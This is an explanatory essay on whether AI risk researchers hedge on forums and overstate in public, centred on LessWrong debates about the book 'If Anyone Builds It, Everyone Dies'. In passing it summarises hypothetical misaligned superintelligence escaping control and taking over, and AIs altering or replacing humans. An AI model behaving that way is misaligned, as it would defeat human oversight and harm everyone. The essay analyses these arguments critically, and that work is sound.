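# Charges that AI risk researchers hedge on forums and overstate in public

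## What the charge says and what would prove it

Some researchers believe that advanced artificial intelligence could end human life. Critics accuse some of them of arguing this confidently in public while qualifying it among colleagues. The public arguments appear in trade books, newspaper articles, interviews and testimony to legislators. The arguments among colleagues appear on two online forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a site about clear reasoning, and it became a place for early debate on AI risk. The Alignment Forum is its companion site for technical work on making AI systems do what their makers intend.

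Forums and newspapers reward different kinds of writing. Forum readers expect writers to attach probabilities to forecasts and to hedge, which means adding conditions, probabilities and exceptions that narrow what a claim commits them to. People there hedge even posts about arguing. Screwtape (2023), in *Mob and Bailey*, claims to be "moderately confident" that the post improves on an existing idea, and *Motte/bailey doctrine is often a byproduct of distributed argumentation* opens with "confidence: I think I'm on to something". A newspaper editor would cut both phrases, so some difference in tone between a researcher's forum posts and opinion pieces is normal and does not prove the charge by itself.

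The main disputes involve a fairly small cast:

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that worked for years on the mathematics of AI alignment before it turned to public communication.
- Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone else in the field.
- Nate Soares is MIRI's president and Yudkowsky's co-author on the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
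- Paul Christiano led work on aligning language models at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center.
- Ryan Greenblatt, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their users.
- The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit under the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario "AI 2027".

### The motte and the bailey

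The usual name for the offence is motte-and-bailey, a term the philosopher Nicholas Shackel coined in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005). The motte of a medieval castle was a stone tower on a mound, safe but dark and dank. The bailey was the desirable land around it, protected only against small raids by a ditch. People lived in the bailey, fled to the motte during a serious attack, and returned once the attackers gave up. Shackel complained that postmodernist philosophers treat their doctrines the same way. They hold an exciting claim that they cannot defend, retreat under pressure to a dull one that nobody would attack, and return to the exciting one when the critic has gone. He called this "systematic vacillation". He later gave an example on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics. Someone says that morality is socially constructed, which sounds like a radical thesis about right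 and wrong, but when questioned explains that they mean only that society shapes people's beliefs about right and wrong.

Scott Alexander popularized the term in *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. In one of his examples, about AI, he wrote that some people defend the certainty of a "singularity" by defining it as a time when technology has become too strange to imagine, and few would deny that such a time will come. The rest of the time, they use the word to mean an intelligence explosion, a far more specific scenario that needs far more evidence.

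To prove the charge, a critic therefore has to show that the same speaker makes two distinct claims, one strong and one weak. The critic also has to show that the speaker falls back on the weak claim because somebody has challenged the strong one, and later returns to the strong claim as if the defence of the weak one had covered it.

A motte-and-bailey charge requires showing that the researcher later returned to the strong claim. Someone who drops a strong claim under criticism and stays with the weak one has legitimately conceded a point. Shackel's image also implies that the person would rather defend the strong claim (the bailey) than the weak one (the motte). If a researcher would be content for the public to believe only the weak claim, the charge does not apply.

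Shackel resists calling the pattern a fallacy. He points out in Practical Ethics that a doctrine is a body of propositions, and only an argument can be fallacious. Someone commits a fallacy when they offer reasons for the motte as if they were reasons for the bailey. For example, someone might argue that because superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work) could be hard to control, it will kill everyone.

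The charge against AI risk researchers differs from Shackel's pattern. His postmodernists switch between positions as critics come and go, whereas the researchers supposedly hold both positions at once, before two audiences. A commenter on Shackel's blog post described something close to this, in which cranks tell lay audiences conspiracy stories about vaccines or genetically modified crops but claim to experts that they are only sceptical or concerned. The commenter thought this analogous to Shackel's pattern but not quite the same, and the difference affects what counts as proof. To show a retreat, the critic has to find the challenge that produced it, so a qualified forum post is not enough by itself. If a researcher published the post before anybody objected, on a site that anyone can read, the hedges were part of the position from the start. The public text may still mislead people,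 but that is a separate complaint and needs separate evidence.

### Five ways to look inconsistent

These disputes tend to begin when somebody compares two quotations and finds that they do not match. At least five things can cause the mismatch, and an invented researcher, Vera, can illustrate each.

Vera tells a newspaper that she expects superintelligence to kill everyone. In the same week she writes on a forum that she expects humanity to survive it. These statements contradict each other, and no missing detail reconciles them. This is always a fault, though it remains unclear whether she is deceiving the newspaper's readers, deceiving the forum's readers, or merely confused.

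Now suppose a radio host asks Vera for her P(doom), her probability of a catastrophic outcome from AI, and she says 40%, while her latest forum post says 15%. On the radio she was thinking of AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes, whether or not people survive. On the forum she was estimating the chance that everyone dies. Both numbers can be right, because a takeover might leave survivors. A P(doom) means little until the speaker names the outcome, the period and the conditions, and giving different answers to different questions is not a fault. Vera is at fault, however, if the host treats her 40% as the chance of extinction and she doesn't correct the mistake.

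A claim that appears once with its conditions and once without them is harder to judge. On the forum Vera puts extinction at 90% if somebody builds superintelligence with current methods by 2040, and gives even odds that somebody will. The 90% is a conditional probability: it assumes that the building happens. On television she says that there is a 90% chance of AI killing everyone. By her own figures the chance is

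0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45,

plus whatever she allows for extinction by AI in the worlds where nobody builds superintelligence that way by 2040. Unless that remainder is large, viewers come away with roughly double her real estimate, and she is at fault. Had she left out only "assuming no nuclear war first", a war to which she gives 1%, the omission would have moved the estimate by about one percentage point, and nobody should care. What matters is how much work the condition was doing.

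Vera spends her ten minutes before a legislative committee on how AI systems might escape control and leaves out the research she finds promising. She writes about both on the forum. Everything she tells the committee is true. Such selective emphasis is ordinary advocacy, and nobody can cover everything in ten minutes. It becomes a fault when she can foresee that her listeners will infer something she believes is false, such as that researchers have no idea how to proceed.

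Some campaigners defend the practice openly. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* recommends putting two statements next to each other on television. The first is that a list of people whom the audience likes agree that superintelligence should not be built, and the second is that a rogue superintelligence might kill us all. The commenter would usually not use up the audience's attention explaining that not everyone on the list accepts the second statement, but thinks it would probably be a mistake to claim falsely that they all do. Many viewers will infer from the placement alone that they all do, so omitting the explanation and making the false claim differ less in what viewers end up believing than the commenter allows.

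Finally, Vera may have written 10% on the forum in 2021 and 70% in a book in 2025 because she changed her mind in between. If so, both statements were sincere when she made them, and they do not conflict. She would be at fault if she kept promoting the older text as her current view or denied the change when asked.

### Why a group makes a poor defendant

Vera is one person, but people who make the charge often aim it at a group, such as "doomers" or "the AI safety community", whose members don't all believe the same things. If one researcher thinks extinction is nearly certain and another thinks the risk is 5%, they disagree with each other, but neither has contradicted themselves.

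Readers can easily mistake a disagreement between several people for one person's inconsistency. Screwtape scripts a conversation in which Amy questions the value of tautologies and Bob seems to swing between patient explanation and insult. When the same conversation appears again with the insulting lines given to a second person, Bella, the inconsistency disappears. A busy site has more participants, and *Motte/bailey doctrine is often a byproduct of distributed argumentation* imagines a dozen people, some of whom argue for a bold claim, some for a modest one, and some for close variants of each. A reader who meets them all in one thread sees what looks like one side making the bold claim and then retreating to the modest one, though no single participant planned or did this.

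It is also unclear what could refute the charge. *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* describes three factions under one name. Faction A always defends a sensible claim, faction B always makes a crazy one, and faction C makes the crazy claim and falls back on the sensible one when challenged. However many sensible statements a member of A links to in the group's defense, the critic can dismiss them all as the "motte" and correctly point to C as proof that some people do this. No evidence then counts against the accusation, which is a good reason to distrust it in that form.

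Critics of a group can also make the mistake Alexander calls the weak man, which is to attack a real but unrepresentative opponent as if that person spoke for everyone. He treats it as the mirror image of motte-and-bailey. An example would be demanding that Christiano answer for the most extreme prediction on social media. Alexander advises debating specific propositions, since it should then be obvious when somebody changes the topic.

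Still, Shackel argues in Practical Ethics that critics may fairly hold people jointly to account when they declare adherence to the same doctrine; otherwise true believers could push the bailey while others defend the motte for them. That seems right, and it covers co-authors of a book or an institute with an official position, but not everyone who worries about AI. For individuals, one commenter on *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* suggests being suspicious of somebody who disowns the bold claim in private but carefully avoids calling it wrong in public.

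A harder case arises when an author hedges and other people remove the hedges. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* borrows the term "hedge drift" for the loss of caveats as journalists and other researchers retell a claim. An author who wants this to happen gets the benefit of the bold version without ever asserting it. According to the account the post quotes, an author who can foresee the drift and easily prevent it should do so. That is a reasonable standard of care, but failing to meet it would show only negligence, which is much less serious than the original accusation.

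The same post applies the idea to AI. Its author thinks critics have good reason to fear that agreeing with a simple statement will later commit them to something larger. For example, they might agree with the central claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's book and then be held to Yudkowsky's whole way of thinking about the problem, or to a vast regulatory apparatus that other people want to build. The policy writer Dean W. Ball raised a similar objection to the Superintelligence Statement, a 2025 open letter that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. He saw it as a prelude to global institutions with a monopoly on the technology, for which no consensus exists. These are worries about coalitions, in which one person supplies the simple statement and another supplies the sweeping policy. The post's author thinks MIRI has mostly avoided this fault by stating its larger demands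 openly, and that other groups have not always done so.

### Possible doom and probable doom

The charge appears in its most general form in a 2025 forum exchange. In *AI Doomerism in 1879*, Gross (2025) pointed to a chapter by the novelist George Eliot in which machines come to displace humanity. A commenter argued that if somebody could foresee the danger in the nineteenth century, modern belief in doom can hardly depend on the technical details of deep learning, the method behind current AI systems. Later in the thread, the commenter accepted that AI could be dangerous, considering this a modest claim that needs little evidence, but held that the claim that doom is likely needs a great deal. The commenter suspected a motte-and-bailey, in which someone asserts the stronger claim but retreats to the modest one when challenged.

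The strong and weak claims are certainly distinct, but it is much less clear that any one person moved between them. The participant who argued in the thread that terrible outcomes remain plausible had professed only moderate concern and a lot of uncertainty, so had no stronger claim to retreat from. That participant also asked for "specific people/public statements", and the commenter answered by restating the thesis about where belief in doom comes from. Later the commenter pointed to the announcement of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which makes the strong claim with a condition attached but no probability. That is a public statement by named people, but proving the charge would also require evidence that Yudkowsky or Soares, when challenged, said only that AI might be dangerous and later returned to the strong claim. The thread contains no such evidence, and the weak claim in it comes from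 someone else.

A charge is worth testing only if it names a person or organisation. The evidence should give the exact words, date and audience of each statement, and show whether the qualified version came before or after anybody objected. The next step is to check whether both statements could be true, by restoring any missing conditions and seeing whether the outcomes and periods match. If no single set of beliefs would make both statements sincere, and the dates rule out a change of mind, the person or organisation has misled somebody.

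If a researcher's forum posts and public statements differ, the last question is whether an ordinary reader who sees only the public text would come away with a false idea of what the researcher believes. Understatement can mislead as well as overstatement. A researcher who privately expects catastrophe but speaks to legislators only of "challenges" misleads them as surely as one who presents a 15% risk as a certainty.

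## The title "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explain why they expect artificial superintelligence to kill everyone. Little, Brown and Company published the book on 16 September 2025. Soares, in *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, described it to forum readers as a concise book of about 60,000 words for a broad audience. Within days of publication, other AI safety researchers were arguing on LessWrong about what the title committed Yudkowsky and Soares to claiming.

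The authors make their central claim in three forms:

- The title has one condition, that somebody builds "it", and no exceptions.
- In the thesis sentence, which also appears on the book's website, the builders use "anything remotely like current techniques" and work from "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". If any company or group in the world creates a superintelligence that way, everyone on Earth will die.
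- The online FAQ has a page headed *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, where the authors write that the title "isn't intended to communicate complete certitude". They compare it to shouting "Don't drink that! You'll die!" at a friend who is raising a vial of poison. They grant that a brilliant doctor might still save the friend, with a miracle cure that leaves the friend paralysed from the neck down.

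The thesis sentence softens the title by limiting the claim to machines built in certain ways, but it is just as confident, and the next sentence is "We are not exaggerating for effect." The FAQ expresses less confidence, though it is hard to tell how much less because it gives no number. It says AI is "overwhelmingly more likely" to kill everyone, and that people's loved ones will die "with very high probability" unless the international community intervenes.

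The dispute is about the lesser conditions, since all three forms keep the largest one, which is that somebody builds superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares put that condition on the cover, whereas the invented researcher Vera misled her television audience by dropping it. A reader who thinks the book predicts extinction whatever anybody does has misread the title.

In the poison comparison, the person shouting knows the vial contains poison and is unsure only whether a doctor could help afterwards. Most critics of the book are unsure whether it contains poison at all. Somebody who thought there was a one-in-five chance of poison would be right to knock the vial out of the friend's hand, but "you'll die" would misreport what they believed. So the comparison excuses the title only if the authors are nearly sure they are right about the danger. It is also slightly at odds with their denial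 that they are exaggerating for effect, since people who shout at a friend in danger do leave out qualifications for effect. The two are consistent if the missing qualification is tiny.

A motte-and-bailey involves a retreat under challenge, so the dates also matter. The book's website displayed the full thesis sentence while it was still taking pre-orders and advertising an author event on 4 September, so the limits on technique and understanding were public before the LessWrong argument began. The disclaimer of certitude is harder to date. It was online in September, but by then people were already complaining that the authors were overconfident.

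### Raemon's case for the title

LessWrong writer Raemon (2025), who wanted the book to succeed, answered the complaints on 20 September in *The title is reasonable*. He separated three objections he had heard from different people.

Some people said that the authors had exaggerated. Raemon takes this as a charge of dishonesty and agrees that it would be serious. But he calls it clearly false, because both men have written consistently for years as though they believe the title literally. Others said that the authors were wildly overconfident and would cost the whole field its credibility. Raemon takes this to mean that they made obvious mistakes in reasoning, which he denies. That is a fairly demanding test for overconfidence, since people can be overconfident without making an obvious mistake at any step of their argument.

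He had the most sympathy for the third objection, that the most visible spokespeople tend to have the most extreme and simplistic views, and that the public may be misled about details when a similar thesis would have been correct. He agreed that outreach rewards sensationalism, but thought that a bias towards reassurance pushes in the opposite direction. He advised the critics to write up what they thought was true. The safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that very few people would read the less sensational version, and Raemon added a footnote accepting that such writing starts at a disadvantage.

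Raemon spends much of the post reading the thesis closely. He points out that the authors don't claim superintelligence will arrive soon or take any particular form. They also don't claim that every useful AI is deadly, and they express some hope for narrow systems that work on biomedical problems. He takes "it" to mean an AI smart enough to be confident of defeating humanity, including a somewhat weaker one that could manoeuvre its way into more power without getting caught.

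Raemon reads "current techniques" as those that grow an AI rather than craft it. Kraus (2025) explains the distinction in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book. Engineers arrange billions of numbers into a mathematical structure, and a fairly simple procedure adjusts the numbers as it works through trillions of words of text. The finished numbers determine how the system behaves, but nobody can tell what it will do by looking at them. Raemon admits that the book is slightly unclear about how much "current techniques" covers.

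If the thesis is that a superintelligence built with today's methods and knowledge would kill everyone, it is compatible with several kinds of optimism. Someone can accept it and still expect researchers to become able to predict how the next model will behave, or expect at least one careful company to stop in time. In an alternative title for the post, Raemon wrote that he did not believe the critics really disagreed much with the core thesis, if they paid attention to what the book actually says.

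But narrowing the thesis makes it less informative about the future. Raemon writes in a footnote that if humanity survives because people learned useful things, he would not count that as happening anywhere near the current level of understanding. Taken strictly, this means that only survival through luck or an AI's goodwill could show the thesis to be false. People expect knowledge to advance, so a reader who wants to know what will happen to their children needs a broader claim.

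His definition of "it" causes a similar difficulty. A commenter, sjadler, had read the book as arguing that a superintelligence could kill everyone, not as assuming it. Kraus quotes a description from the book under which a superintelligence exceeds every human at almost every mental task. That does not guarantee victory over eight billion people, and Kraus treats it as an open question whether a hostile AI would win. If "it" means an AI that can defeat humanity, the definition settles that question and the authors have less to prove. Raemon replied that the authors answer different objections with different arguments, including one about what a superior intellect could accomplish.

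Raemon is less sure than the authors. If anyone built "it", he puts about 60% on everyone dying and about 80% on an "unrecoverably catastrophic" result, which leaves about 20% for catastrophes that some people survive. He attributes the other 20% to luck and to the chance that his picture of the situation is wrong.

So a man who defends the title gives it a 40% chance of being literally false even if its condition is met. In a section he added later, he writes that the authors are "basically correct" to think everyone's death overwhelmingly likely, which fits badly with his 60% estimate of that outcome. He may mean that the belief is reasonable given what they know, as he says at the start of the post. He imagines a 1950s book called "Nuclear War would kill us all", and thinks its claim would have been incorrect but not unreasonable to argue for. He also says that "maybe" the authors' allies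 could have united behind something like "If anyone builds it, everyone loses".

### Greenblatt's motte-and-bailey charge

In the comments on *The title is reasonable*, Greenblatt objected that the authors "clearly intend to make a pretty broad claim", and not the narrow one that Raemon had described. He said that this felt like a motte-and-bailey, and he wrote out both halves:

- The motte is that everyone would die if somebody "literally used something remotely like current scaled up methods without improved understanding" to build superintelligence directly.
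- The bailey is that "on the current trajectory" everyone will die if somebody builds superintelligence, unless there is a miracle or a long pause, for example one of more than 15 years.

The gap between them depends on what happens before superintelligence. Greenblatt expects that companies will first have huge amounts of labour from AI systems that fall short of it. If those systems do much of the research, the methods and understanding that produce superintelligence are unlikely to resemble today's. He thinks it pretty likely that even the basic approach to building AI will have changed completely. The default course of events would then fall outside a narrow reading of "current techniques", though he does not claim that the new approach will be safer. He finds it plausible that humans will lose control before then, but he doesn't think it overwhelmingly likely and doesn't think the book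 argues for it convincingly.

Greenblatt is fairly sure that the authors mean to cover this scenario anyway. As he understands their view, a company that hands its research over to AIs developed in roughly today's way is still using something remotely like current techniques. His main disagreement with the book is about what would happen next. He guesses that things would go fine if those earlier AIs had good judgement and were well aligned, meaning that they reliably did what their makers intended, because they would develop much better safety methods themselves.

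The commenter Vaniver found this "wild" and asked why it matters that the future will be different if current techniques look lethal and future ones might be worse. That is a good reason to stay worried, but it does not close the gap that Greenblatt identified, because evidence that one drug is lethal does not show that its untested replacement is lethal too. Vaniver also remarked that if people solve the alignment problem there will no longer be an alignment problem, and that Yudkowsky and Soares would surely agree. Greenblatt answered that nobody would need to solve the whole problem at the start. It might be enough to align systems just capable enough to replace human researchers, which he considers far easier than aligning something vastly smarter than people. Those systems could then work on aligning their successors.

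Raemon conceded that his phrasing was "kinda motte-and-bailey-ish, although not that Motte-and-Bailey-ish". He maintained that the words "anything like" set a very high bar for falling outside the thesis, one that ordinary progress at the current rate would not clear. But he accepted that people could reasonably disagree with the authors about how different the techniques and understanding would have to be, and he thought this important enough to add to the post.

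This moves the thesis back towards the broad claim, because it now covers much future progress as well as the present. Greenblatt agreed that the bar is higher than what a field of similar size would achieve in the next ten years, but he asked whether the thesis could still apply after a million AIs somewhat smarter than humans had each spent 100 years on the problem. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought it very unlikely that anybody could get that much work out of such systems without slowing down first.

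Greenblatt disagreed, but admitted that he had not analysed the question properly and expected to end up thinking the risk was higher than he had before. In a calculation he later called crude, he estimated about a 70% chance of failing to produce AIs fit to take over the safety work with the effort he expects from companies, and about 25% with ideal effort. He soon decided that one input to the 70% figure was too pessimistic. Even so, estimates like these suggest that he objects to how certain the broad claim is, rather than finding it absurd.

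Another commenter, Ben Pace, denied that this was a classic motte-and-bailey, because in those the motte does not represent the bailey. He gave the example of a believer who argues that some deity probably exists and then, once people accept this, makes extreme demands about their sex lives and donations. He thought the warning about current techniques was close to the policy of shutting down AI development. He did not regard the warning as a technicality, because most people have never heard of the danger and would happily approve a training run that killed them. A commenter called speck1447 pointed out that Greenblatt's comment had explained why he thought the motte did not represent the bailey here, and Pace replied, "Yeah that's fair."

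Pace conceded that Greenblatt had supplied the argument, not that it was correct. He had also compared the motte with a policy, whereas Greenblatt's bailey is a prediction about where the current trajectory leads. Two claims can support the same policy and still differ greatly in probability.

The thread does not show Yudkowsky or Soares retreating to the narrow claim and later returning to the broad one. By Greenblatt's account, both deliberately hold the broad claim. Raemon offered the narrow claim in their defence, and the phrasing he apologised for was his own. Soares joined the thread to argue for the broad claim. He said he was sceptical that people could stack up lots of "dumb labor" from weak AIs into a solution, and that they would predictably not learn enough before a mistake becomes fatal.

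### What counts as dying

Greenblatt had a separate objection to the second half of the title, and it begins with the price of keeping people alive. An AI that expanded its industry as fast as possible would make Earth uninhabitable, for instance by boiling the oceans. He estimates that avoiding this might delay the AI by something between a week and a year, and that each year of delay would cost it about one part in three billion of the resources it could eventually use. For a person with a million dollars, the same fraction would be

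$1,000,000 ÷ 3,000,000,000 ≈ $0.0003,

or about a thirtieth of a cent. An AI that cared even slightly about human survival might pay that. Greenblatt also thinks the authors should have taken more seriously the possibility of trade, in which somebody else, such as a distant alien civilisation, rewards the AI for sparing humans.

Soares answered that his case had never rested on how large a share of the universe the AI would have to give up. However small the share, the AI would need a reason to give it up, and nobody knows how to provide one. An AI might pick up a little concern for humans along with a jumble of other preferences, but the FAQ entry *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* describes caring about people "in the right way" as a narrow target. Soares added in the thread that the preferences in such a jumble would interfere with one another. He expects that humans would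 get a distorted ending rather than a small happy one. Raemon paraphrases the book's analogy: people keep dogs as pets, but they don't keep wolves, and an AI that wanted pets might change humans as much as people changed wolves.

Soares then gave two reasons why he would say that everyone dies and Greenblatt would not. He thought survival was less likely than Greenblatt did, and he counted more outcomes as death. These included the AI replacing humans with creatures that are to us what dogs are to wolves, and the AI selling digital backups of humanity to aliens. He was comfortable describing many such outcomes to a broad audience as "we'd die", especially in something as short as a book title, because a caveat about aliens would confuse and frustrate most people. He encouraged critics who thought the title hid an important nuance to state it in plain language.

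Greenblatt accepted most of this definition, though at first sight it fits the critics' charge of using a plain word for the public and a looser definition for colleagues, and might even seem to contradict the promise not to exaggerate. He was happy to count it as death if an AI scanned people into computers without their consent, or altered them in ways they would find horrifying. He told Soares that the difference in definitions didn't matter much, because he was thinking of people who are alive in the normal sense, and he expects there to be some in most worlds where AI takes over. Keeping them alive would take from about the same resources as keeping digital copies to a thousand times as much, which would still be very little for an AI in control of everything.

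Greenblatt therefore objects more to the word "everyone" than to "dies". He thinks that an AI takeover would kill most people in expectation, and puts the chance that it would kill literally everyone at about 30%. By that estimate, the title would have about a 70% chance of being wrong even if superintelligence made a takeover certain. He still would not call it a good outcome if 80% of humanity survived a violent takeover, and he thinks that a takeover would destroy most of the value of the long-run future whether or not anyone survived. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he argues that people should probably not act very differently if they come to think extinction in a takeover is 10% likely instead of 90%.

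Raemon agreed that the possibility of AIs being slightly kind when it takes very little was "a fine reason to disagree with the literal title", though he did not find it very likely. He pointed out that Europeans had wiped out large parts of populations and moved the survivors onto reservations, and he expects AIs to be much less nice than those Europeans were. His 60% estimate would rise if he adopted Soares's broader sense of death, but presumably not beyond the 80% he gives to all unrecoverable catastrophes.

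### Sincerity, wording and evidence

The record contradicts the charge of insincerity. Kraus recalls that in April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" and called survival "unattainable". He posted this on April Fool's Day, but Kraus regards the joke as a pretence and describes Yudkowsky's pessimism as stable since then. Yudkowsky also told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. The title is milder than either statement because it predicts death only if someone builds the AI. If Yudkowsky were hedging among colleagues and overstating to the public, his 2022 post, which he wrote for LessWrong, should be more cautious than the title, but it is bleaker.

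There is less evidence that Soares is sincere, but he defended the title at length to the readers best able to find its flaws. Scott Alexander, reviewing the book on his blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks that MIRI and its more moderate critics both honestly believe what they say, though each side also happens to think its own message is better publicity. That coincidence is a good reason to check for sincerity, and the years of consistent writing are evidence of it. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, rejected both the title and the thesis in the LessWrong thread but did not think the authors had committed any "great epistemic sin".

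Whether the title overstates the thesis depends on which version of the thesis the authors hold. It greatly overstates Raemon's narrow version, because it leaves out a limit that may exclude the most likely route to superintelligence. It is a fair headline for the broad version, omitting only a few exceptions that the authors consider remote. The authors probably hold the broad version, since Greenblatt attributes it to them, "anything remotely like" is an expansive phrase, and Soares argued for it when he could have disowned it. The loose wording is mostly in the thesis sentence, which doesn't make clear whether a superintelligence designed largely by other AIs would count as a product of current techniques.

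An endorsement by the former White House official Jon Wolfsthal shows what a well-informed reader might take away. On the site where Yudkowsky and Soares promote the book, he calls it a compelling case that superhuman AI "would almost certainly lead to global human annihilation". His "almost certainly" leaves a little doubt, but he omits the condition about methods. If Yudkowsky and Soares mean the broad claim, he has understood them well. The subtitle, *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, is if anything broader than the title, because in the book's takeover story a superhuman system has to improve itself before it becomes a true superintelligence.

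The title can still be awkward for people who like the book but doubt the claim. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, preferred to abbreviate it to "IABI" because the full title makes it hard to endorse the book without also affirming that everyone dies. He also said that the title may be reasonable because the authors do defend the claim, but that this does not make the claim itself reasonable. Raemon's post tends to blur this distinction.

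The critics have the stronger case on that question. Kraus argues that the book's thesis depends on three things it has not settled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what will happen before anybody builds a superhuman system. On the first, he complains that the book relies too heavily on analogies. It compares training an AI with natural selection, which gave humans a taste for ice cream as a side effect, but no engineer could pause evolution, test the results and make changes. On the second, he notes that close monitoring and tighter security could block several steps in the takeover story, and that other AI agents might oppose the one trying to take over.

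Nanda's objection is more general. He had not finished the book, but understood it to defend a probability above 98%, and he thought the situation was too complicated to justify that confidence without extremely good arguments and preferably a lot of data. Many of the arguments left him thinking that they might be right but that something totally different might also be true, so his real objection was not to any single step. He found a claim of more than 20% "highly defensible" and enough to support many of the same conclusions. Raemon replied that reducing the book to a percentage ignores its actual arguments. That is a fair complaint about how people discuss the book, but if the arguments are each only plausible, they cannot support near-certainty unless any one of them would be enough alone.

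The authors do think some of them would be enough alone. Their best candidate is the jump from AIs that people can safely study to the first AI that could kill everyone. They argue that a safety method tested only on the weaker systems has never been tested in the conditions where it must work, much as a spacecraft tested on Earth has never been near Mars. Kraus accepts that such a jump would be dangerous but finds no clear reason in the book to expect such a sharp break. If capabilities grow more gradually, each generation of AI might help people make the next one safe.

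This is also where Greenblatt and his Redwood colleague Buck Shlegeris disagree with Soares. Shlegeris said in the thread that a lot will have changed by the time anyone can build superintelligence. He thought it far from obvious that the changes would be enough, but expected them to reduce the risk substantially. Soares asked for something more concrete, but acknowledged that if there is one story in which the situation improves, there might be many more, which would favour better odds. He doubts that weaker AIs can do the necessary work, or that humans could tell whether the AIs had done it. He may be right, but his arguments leave too much doubt to justify "overwhelmingly".

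## Whether the book asked readers to share its authors' confidence

Greenblatt and Raemon argued about what the title claims. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog instead argued, in a critical review, that Yudkowsky and Soares had not given readers enough reason to be as pessimistic as they are. He put the chance of a misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6%.

He reached that figure by listing five things that could prevent the disaster, and he estimated each on the assumption that the earlier ones had failed. He gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents, 70% that ordinary training makes them safe enough, 70% that better methods work where ordinary training did not, 60% that people shut the AIs down after a near miss, and 20% that the AIs prove unable to defeat humanity. The disaster happens only if all five fail:

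0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026.

He still called the situation dire, and thought his readers likelier to die this way than in a car accident.

Max Harms, who researches alignment at MIRI, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He distrusts estimates built from many stages, because middling guesses at each stage can make almost any outcome look unlikely. As a parody, he gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, which gives a 63% chance that everyone dies. He adds that a ban, before or after a near miss, is what Yudkowsky and Soares want, so it hardly counts against a title that begins with "if". Without the two stages in which people might stop, the blogger's figures give 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.072, or about 7%, which is still far from "everyone dies".

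### What a flat statement conveys

Harms distinguishes the claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods from the claim that readers should be more than 90% confident of this. He says the authors argue only for the first, and that a reviewer who faults them for not justifying extreme pessimism has misunderstood the argument.

The two theses are different. "It will rain tomorrow" is true or false depending on the weather, whereas "I'm 90% sure it will rain tomorrow" describes the speaker's confidence and can be true even if the day stays dry. But a flat statement also conveys that the speaker believes it. Somebody who says "it will rain tomorrow, though I'd put it at 40%" has taken back the first half. An extreme case is Moore's paradox, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore. The sentence "it's raining, but I don't believe it" could be true, yet nobody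 can sensibly assert it.

How much confidence a flat statement conveys depends on the setting. A friend who says the shop will be open may be 85% sure, and nobody feels deceived if it is shut. A doctor who says "this will kill you" should be surer, because the patient will act on it. The book's title is more like the doctor's warning, especially since Yudkowsky and Soares deny that it is hyperbole. It conveys that they are nearly certain.

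This seems to be an accurate report of what they believe. Harms guesses that Yudkowsky is about 99% sure of an existential catastrophe if somebody builds a strong superintelligence without a breakthrough in alignment. Yudkowsky does not endorse that number. He opposes giving probabilities of doom, partly because his own estimates have been so unstable.

Readers could see the same evidence as Yudkowsky and still be less sure, as a reply under Harms's post illustrates with an example. Suppose Yudkowsky starts at 80% and the blogger Bentham's Bulldog at 0.2%. After seeing the same evidence, they could reasonably end at 99% and 5%. The evidence multiplies the odds by roughly 25 in both cases, from 4:1 to 99:1 for Yudkowsky and from 1:499 to 1:19 for the blogger. A reader who went from 0.2% to 99% would have overreacted to that evidence.

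This supports Harms, but it also shows that the evidence explains little of the gap. Nearly all of the gap was there at the start, and a critic can fairly ask why anyone should start at 80%. Harms regards attacks on the authors' confidence as ad hominem and says that the blogger knows almost nothing about the experiences and prior beliefs behind it, but this is also true of most people who buy the book.

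Harms also turned the accusation of overconfidence around, arguing that someone who gives this disaster a 2.6% chance is 97.4% sure of avoiding it. Commenters replied that "confidence" has other meanings. One took it to mean narrow error bars, and thought Bentham's Bulldog much less confident than the book's authors because he had expressed so much doubt about his own estimate. Another measured it against what people would expect beforehand. By that measure, someone who gives an obscure blogger a 55% chance of winning the 2028 US presidential election is wildly overconfident, even though 55% is close to a coin toss. Harms called this a good point and said he would ask Bentham's Bulldog which meaning he had intended. Harms's countercharge works only if confidence means a probability close to 0 or 100%. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, he concedes that it is fair to criticise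 Yudkowsky as overconfident, and that Yudkowsky is at the very least "rhetorically bombastic".

### The lay reader's error

Harms says that a non-expert who finishes the book about as pessimistic as its authors "is making an error". He attributes the authors' pessimism to years of looking for solutions and finding none. He thinks no single book on a wild and controversial topic should leave anyone extremely confident.

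A commenter asked why the book has that title if it wasn't meant to convince people of it. An obscure philosophical project, the commenter suggested, could have had a title like "On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies", the title of Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity. Harms answered that he thought the book was meant to convince people to take the risk seriously. He did not think the authors had intended to make readers see the title's claim as clearly true, though he had earlier called a similar suggestion pure speculation.

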